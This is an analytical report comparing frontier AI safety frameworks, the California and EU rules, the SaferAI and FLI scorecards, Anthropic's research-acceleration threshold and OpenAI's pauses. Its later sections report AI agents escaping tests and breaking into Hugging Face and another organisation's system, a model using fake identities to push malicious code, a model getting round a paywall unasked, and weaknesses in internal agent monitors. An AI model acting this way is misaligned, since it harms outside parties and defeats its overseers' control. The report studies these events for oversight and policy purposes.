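OpenAI appears most often partly because it has published a compliance document that readers can compare with the law line by line. A company that was vaguer about its compliance could look better in such a table because readers would have less to check.

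The second row matters most. Under the Code, companies should not continue developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but it had already signed the Code, so its European commitments still include a version of that promise. Meta refused to sign, yet its April framework contains an explicit rule for stopping development. In each case the company decides which risks are acceptable, although a company that relies on the Code must justify its criteria to a regulator.

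### Why companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain a voluntary policy and a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, does not depend on a legal threshold for computing power, and covers practices beyond legal requirements.

This division has advantages. The law's minimum of 50 casualties is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition, so a single document would have to use two definitions of severe harm. A separate policy also lets a company set rules for a danger before lawmakers recognise it. Anthropic and OpenAI both had thresholds for automated AI research before SB 53 existed, and the law still has none.

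Companies also have a self-interested reason to keep the documents apart, which is to limit their legal risk. California can fine a company for failing to follow its own frontier AI framework, so the company's lawyers will prefer "may" to "will" in that document, and the ambitious commitments will tend to end up in the other one. OpenAI's rule on halting development, for example, appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

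The voluntary policy may still have some legal force. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever those statements appear. If a company promised in its voluntary policy to test every model for self-replication but knew it had no such tests, the promise might be misleading. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would not prevent a company from making a sincere promise and later withdrawing it.

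California's Attorney General might argue that OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is part of its legal framework under SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition well. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and its compliance framework together describe its practices, and the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes decisions. OpenAI would reply that it has clearly designated one document for California, and a court might have to settle the question.

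On balance, the arrangement makes each document's purpose clearer but weakens the commitments that matter most. It can also mislead readers, since someone who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, could miss that its compliance framework covers cyber offence. Both companies could reduce the confusion by publishing a list of all their commitments and marking those they consider legally binding. Moving the rules on halting development into the enforceable document would be a better remedy, but the companies have little incentive to do so while the law penalises them for breaking commitments but not for making weak ones.

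### How well California can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the logic behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules.

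The report calls the law a critical first step and identifies three areas California must strengthen: its capacity for evaluation and assessment, the information it receives about serious incidents, and its response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Since working on the report, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

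SB 53 supports the report's concern about verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the law gives it no express power to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit. If a developer falsely claimed that its monitors covered all internal use of a model, the state would probably find out only after an incident or from an employee who came forward.

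SB 53's whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, so an engineer who noticed that someone had switched off a monitor might have less specific protection than the safety team responsible for it. Companies must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which could help the Attorney General in a lawsuit.

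Illinois lawmakers sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act follows the Californian model but adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, with rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. An auditor could check whether a company's monitors run as described, but a favourable audit would show only that the company followed its framework, not that the framework was adequate.

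The EU's regulators receive more information. Under the Code, a company reporting on a new model must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials could use these samples to see whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The public sees much less, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

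### The first test of the EU's powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, has been able to enforce the AI Act against model developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine developers, evaluate their models itself and restrict the models' availability in the EU. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

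Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that the first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

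Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The outcome may depend on whether the law covers the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports that reading because it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's reach.

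If the exemption covers all testing, the EU's rules on loss of control will be weakest when a developer knows least about its model. But without an exemption for testing, researchers might avoid realistic tests because any failure could lead to a fine. A sensible rule would exempt experiments that stay inside the laboratory and apply the law once a model affects people or computers outside it.

### Official guidance in China and proposals in the United States

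China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It carries no penalties of its own and sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is more specific about who must decide and when. It has three tiers and an ethics committee that approves some releases.

In the United States, the proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, would have the government set thresholds instead of companies. It calls for a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. They would test the scale against real incidents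 and publish it within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

The proposal compares its scale to the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and to laboratory biosafety levels. The comparison works fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, where officials could set levels according to what a model helps people do, but less well for loss of control. The danger from a quantity of plutonium depends largely on properties that inspectors can measure, while the danger from an AI model also depends on what its developer connects it to and whether it behaves differently during tests. A useful scale would therefore have to rate each use of a model separately. Six months is a short time to agree on such a scale, given that OpenAI still describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

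Anthropic has lobbied Congress for a different federal law. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports on a draft bill, obtained by Politico, that would let the government issue a "blocking order" against a model. The order would require an imminent risk of death or serious harm to at least 50 people, or a risk of at least $1 billion in property damage. The state laws use similar figures, but in California they determine which risks a company must plan for, often years before any harm. In the draft bill, they could force officials to wait until a model that had already escaped its developer's control threatened dozens of lives.

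## What the scoring studies found

The laws require companies to publish frameworks but do not rank them, so most public scores come from non-profits, and these scores are low. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, gives no framework more than 34 percent. The experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute give no company more than a B-.

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed an early rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F. They did not apply it to any company.

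### How the two studies grade

SaferAI released scores on 65 criteria in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered. The full study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, followed in December, and SaferAI has revised it since. It covers the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, and it adapts its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

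- risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk leads to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company accepts and what thresholds follow from that
- risk treatment, meaning safeguards and the checks on whether they still work
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who can object and what the public learns.

Each mark is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework gets zero for anything it doesn't mention, and committing firmly with "will" earns a higher mark than "may consider". One researcher marked the first three dimensions, another marked governance, and two more then reviewed everything. For each of the 780 marks, SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

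The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader and less mechanical. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern frameworks. The others cover topics such as testing, recorded harms and whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

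The two projects are not fully independent. The institute took its four framework indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel chose the grades. Any agreement between the projects about what frameworks lack therefore partly reflects their shared indicators.

### The scores

SaferAI's totals run from 8 to 34 percent.

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
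|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
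| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

OpenAI's score for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, shows how the totals are calculated. Defining the tolerance counts for 80 percent of the score, and OpenAI got 20 percent for it. Having a process for choosing the tolerance counts for the other 20 percent, and OpenAI got zero. Its total is therefore 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 percent.

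Risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of the analysis dimension, and thresholds and related rules make up the other 65 percent. OpenAI scored 16 percent on risk tolerance and 34 percent on thresholds and related rules, which gives a weighted score of about 28 percent for the dimension. Averaging that with its scores on the other three dimensions gives OpenAI's total of 33 percent. Even full marks for how it chose its risk tolerance would have added less than two points to that total.

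The last row of the table shows that a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta has the best mark. SaferAI takes the gap as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. But it notes that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

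The Future of Life Institute's grades follow the American school scale. The winter column comes from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Framework, winter 2025 | Framework, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
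| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while its table gives a C. The table seems right, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored below that. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework when the panel graded them, and their D- grades partly reflect credit for having safety teams.

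Both studies put Anthropic and OpenAI first, and both find that companies rarely quantify their thresholds. They differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher because Meta explained its threat models and post-release monitoring more fully, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. That lead is too small to show which framework is better. The institute's panel rates Google DeepMind's framework higher and credits its plan for matching security to a model's capabilities. AI Lab Watch, which judges safety practice as a whole, scores the two companies much further apart, with Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5 percent.

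### What the frameworks lack

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives its lowest marks for finding risks before release that nobody has yet listed. Nine companies got zero. Amazon got 10 percent, and G42 and NVIDIA got 7 percent each for hinting that their testing might reveal new risks. Meta got 63 percent for watching for new risks after release, because it planned workshops with experts and new tests for whatever they found. No other company got more than 25 percent for this.

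Meta scored highest on risk tolerance at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. The other nine companies scored under 10. SaferAI wants companies to state a limit such as "less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage". OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability of such harm would make it stop. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a safeguard that blocks 95 percent of attacks meets the company's own standard.

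This criterion is demanding because nobody has records of AI sabotage comparable to the records nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a valve fails. A company could meet it with a number it had more or less invented. SaferAI accepts part of this point, suggesting that analysis may require methods that do not exist yet. Governance has more precedent, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A company that combined the best existing governance provisions would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20 percent.

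Companies have borrowed little of this, judging by their governance marks. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive in charge of risk, and only G42 has a formal risk committee of managers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on loss of control, with a median of 6 percent. SaferAI grades this part on "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it is able to. OpenAI scored 30 percent, Google DeepMind 22 and Anthropic 14, while xAI, Naver and Cohere scored zero. OpenAI scored points for listing what its safeguards should achieve, for example that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. SaferAI objects that OpenAI gives no way to measure these goals, but accepts that the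 vagueness may reflect real uncertainty, because researchers do not yet know which methods work.

The institute's panel reached a similar view of existential safety, its name for preparations against extreme risks from future AI systems. It said even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". Some reviewers also doubted the main research programmes. One argued that studying a model's internals can reveal a problem without preventing it.

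The index is less clear about Meta. Its summary lists Meta's loss-of-control provisions among several attempts that panelists judged "entirely inadequate". But in the detailed findings on existential safety, those words come from one reviewer and describe Anthropic's plan. The reviewers there speak favourably of Meta, saying it has begun to engage with frontier risks. Meta still got an F, but the grade also covers research, internal monitoring and support for outside scientists, so it does not show what the reviewers thought of Meta's two-stage tests.

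The panel's comments on Meta's framework are more specific. Reviewers praised the threat modelling but found the treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and complained of undisclosed thresholds and a board with no power over deployment. It is unclear why the index says Meta has backslid on its commitments to pause, since Meta's April framework has a rule for stopping development. The reviewers may have had in mind that Meta's own executives decide when the rule applies.

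At least one of SaferAI's scores is also doubtful. SaferAI reports that no company sets a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and gives xAI zero on this criterion. But the August 2025 xAI framework that SaferAI scored capped answers to restricted queries at fewer than 1 in 20, which looks like such a threshold. SaferAI may have counted the cap under another criterion.

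### Changes without explanations

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, which let it compare the old and new wording.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers will attack the safeguards | xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
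| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research threshold gives an example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind | Will update safety cases after testing and new threat modelling | May update them "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

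All of these changes lowered the companies' marks. xAI, for example, had 18 percent in SaferAI's July 2025 release and has 16 percent now.

SaferAI acknowledges that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, and that an old threshold may have been a bad one. But it objects that neither company published a changelog with reasons, so readers cannot tell whether a change reflects something the company learned or a weaker commitment. It contrasts this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0. A changelog solves the problem only if it is complete, and OpenAI's 2025 list of key changes left out several revised thresholds.

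Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in SaferAI's first ratings of October 2024. Part of the fall may come from a change of method, because the first ratings also counted system cards and research papers, while the later ones counted only frameworks.

### Marks for writing and marks for doing

The most serious objection to these scores is that a company can earn them through writing alone. Amazon got 74 percent for its security measures, the highest mark of the twelve companies, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI got zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon may well have better security than xAI, but the marks do not establish that.

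SaferAI concedes that companies may do more or less than they write in their frameworks. It cites xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. It also concedes that it checks whether a provision exists, not how good it is. A company could score well on the relevant criterion with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it, or with auditors who know little about AI.

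SaferAI replies that its criteria cover only practices it thinks companies should describe in public. It argues that if detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, they provide the accountability that frameworks are meant to create. This is a good answer on the legal point, since California can hold a company only to definite commitments in its framework. The score still does not measure safety, and SaferAI does not claim that it does. SaferAI adds that vague wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn.

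The Future of Life Institute avoids part of the problem by grading companies' conduct, including test results, lawsuits and treatment of whistleblowers, as well as their promises. But companies still control most of the evidence, and the institute has to assume their official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises readers to use the index to compare how companies are run, not to rank their products.

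### Weights and close calls

SaferAI chose its weights by judgement, and the order at the top depends on them. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point, entirely because of higher scores for governance and treatment. OpenAI would be first if the weight of governance were cut from 25 percent to less than about 19 percent and the difference were split equally among the other three dimensions. Anthropic's mark for its Long-Term Benefit Trust alone contributes 1.9 points, nearly twice its lead.

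The marks also leave room for disagreement. SaferAI gives 25 percent for a matter "partially addressed" and 50 percent for one "moderately addressed", and admits that the boundary is not always sharp. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90 percent as a committee that advises management but only 50 percent as a check on management, because leaders can decide without the group. The institute's panel saw the same arrangement and recommended ending leaders' power to override the group. The study gives OpenAI 30 percent for its loss-of-control safeguards, but the printed weights and component marks work out to 32 percent. The difference is too small to change OpenAI's total.

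SaferAI replies that it has published everything a critic needs. Readers can change the weights and check the quotation behind each mark. The institute, by contrast, keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert choose the weights, so readers cannot tell whether a C- reflects broad agreement or is the average of a B and a D-.

Large differences in score are still reliable despite these doubts. No plausible weighting would put Cohere ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic scores at least 16 points higher in every dimension. The order of the top two companies, and of those in fourth to seventh place, is much less reliable.

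### The graders' own interests

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42's rank need not reflect favouritism, because a company that takes advice from an examiner will tend to write what the examiner looks for, but it still deserves little weight. The standard is also SaferAI's own. The 65 criteria come from the 2025 paper on risk management, which three of the study's six authors helped write. They reply that many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey, and that the EU's Code of Practice contains similar provisions.

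The Future of Life Institute wants to steer AI development, and some of its indicators reflect that. It judges companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and on whether they answered its survey. A company could reasonably reject the statement and still have a good framework. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

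The institute replies that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them, though it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. The contested indicators also belong to the information-sharing category, so they affect a company's overall grade but not the separate grade for its framework, which is the better one to use here.

### Marks that newer versions have overtaken

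Most of the leading companies have replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, but the scores in the study are still for the older versions. The last column below is an estimate.

| Company | Version in the study | Main change since | Likely effect on its marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 2025 | Dropped its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; added Risk Reports | Lower for halting development, perhaps higher for reporting |
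| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | Added a threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Higher for loss of control, little change for governance |
| Meta | First version, 2025 | Added tests and a stopping rule for loss of control | Higher for loss of control |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Named loss of control, without a threshold | Slightly higher for coverage of risks |
| xAI | August 2025 | Removed its limits on dishonesty and on answers to restricted queries | Lower for thresholds |

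OpenAI's scores are less outdated, since version 2 of its Preparedness Framework is still in force. But they don't cover its May 2026 compliance framework, which has tiers for loss of control and requires reasons for material changes.

Anthropic's case matters most because its lead is small. It scored 50 percent for its policy on halting development. If that fell to 10 percent and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and drop just behind OpenAI. Yet the institute's panel, which graded Anthropic after version 3.0, raised its framework's grade from C+ to B-, even though it reported that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel evidently gave more weight to the detailed definitions, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the outside reviews of Risk Reports than to the retreat. A new member had also joined the panel since the winter, which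 could account for some of the rise.

A grader who doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused would take few marks off for version 3.0. SaferAI would probably take off more, because its method assumes that companies will keep their promises.

Some of the institute's grades are also out of date. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework, so xAI's D applies to the earlier version, which still had them. The institute gave DeepSeek an F before the company had published a framework.

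## What companies did when thresholds were near

Most known cases of a framework affecting a company's decisions come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have restricted or delayed models because tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. In nearly every case, the company itself decided how close the model was to a threshold, what its framework required and whether it had done enough.

### Anthropic's biological safeguards

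In October 2024, Anthropic admitted small lapses, such as finishing tests three days late. The company judged that they had posed minimal risk, and no outsider is known to have checked that judgment.

Anthropic's policy first had a visible effect on a product in May 2025. Anthropic's tests had clearly ruled out that earlier models had reached the weapons threshold that called for ASL-3 protections. The tests no longer clearly ruled this out for Claude Opus 4, though they did not establish that it had reached the threshold. On 22 May, the company released Opus 4 with the protections in place. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, without them the same day.

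Anthropic was cautious, and no incident had forced it to act. But the protections were ready, so it could follow its policy without delaying the release. It had also relaxed part of the standard eight days earlier by narrowing the range of insiders its security had to guard against.

Anthropic disclosed a longer lapse in August 2026, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). There had been an eleven-month gap, which it had previously missed, in its classifiers for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It raised its estimate of the risk, but to no higher than "low". This lapse was more serious than the late tests of 2024, because classifiers are one of the main protections that Anthropic promises to keep in place. Jailbreak tests are poorly suited to finding such gaps because they attack a working classifier.

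### Anthropic's reports on automated research

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but ruling this out had become a matter of judgement, so it wrote a sabotage risk report on the model in February 2026. The report assessed the chance that the model's own hidden actions would contribute to a catastrophe. It covered much of what Anthropic would have had to include in an affirmative case if the model had crossed the threshold.

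Anthropic piloted a sabotage risk report in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR assessed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the sabotage risk report and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

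METR was more critical of a second document, Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The survey was small, its questions allowed only coarse answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

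Testing was also becoming less useful. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

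The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

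The wording matters because the policy's threshold is a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this. Under version 3.4 of the policy, at least 200 employees should have had the unredacted text, but none is known to have objected publicly to the difference between the two versions.

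Anthropic disclosed a good deal that was unflattering. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had been sceptical of the company's risk reports but changed his mind. He found some of the new information alarming, but he had not expected Anthropic to publish so many of its own mistakes. His approval assumes that the company did not leave out the worst ones.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

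METR's most detailed evidence came from a separate investigation inside Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

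The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
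| Alternative analyses of the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A different comparison period could change the result. METR notes that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20 percent faster, for example, the main estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anthropic's policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which may be a harder standard than METR's.

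The cause of the acceleration is less of an obstacle to meeting the threshold. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the main estimate would attribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI. The policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling. But the 80 percent figure is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

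In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their personal speed-up from the best internal model at about twelve times. This can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The argument has two steps:

- Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
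- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 2² to 3², or four to nine times, as fast.

Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up today is perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This roughly agrees with the poll, but the agreement is weak support because the poll was informal and the calculation depends on a very simple model of research.

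Most of METR's team supported the overall estimate of about two. The estimate applies mainly to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. A model could improve twice as fast at these tasks without improving as quickly at choosing which research question to pursue.

### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had. However, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

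The policy allows a determination on either basis. If METR was right that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in mid-July, the determination may have come almost four months late. The timing suggests that METR's work pressured Anthropic, but the company had warned investors before METR published, so it may have been about to announce the determination anyway.

Anthropic's determination that the threshold was met did not require any work to stop. It also did not by itself require the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November, because any duty to delay also depends on competitors. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, but Anthropic could argue that the policy's rule on outside review does not yet apply, because it based its determination on future models.

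### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was evidence about both the model's ability and OpenAI's safeguards, but it did not in itself cross a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because those thresholds are defined by what a model can do.

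OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of any framework that matches safeguards to capability, because underestimating capability leaves the safeguards too weak. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which means its customers were using a better-protected system than its own researchers were.

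OpenAI quickly stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, while the company tested new safeguards on smaller runs. The framework did not specifically require these pauses after an incident.

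METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that the two organisations found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

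Models from companies other than OpenAI were involved in similar incidents that year. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic also confirmed that Claude had got around a paywall to collect vote counts for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to.

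These incidents are evidence of what models are inclined to do, which the frameworks mostly leave to case-by-case judgement. For example, a testing company's mistake explains how Meta's model reached the internet, but not why the model then attacked an outside system.

### The first Critical rating

The rating of Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI acting on its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

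OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk.

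The framework does not make clear whether a partial pause was enough. OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards and could continue any work that met them. That reading would allow a halt to end on the day it began. A stricter reading would require OpenAI to install and test the safeguards first.

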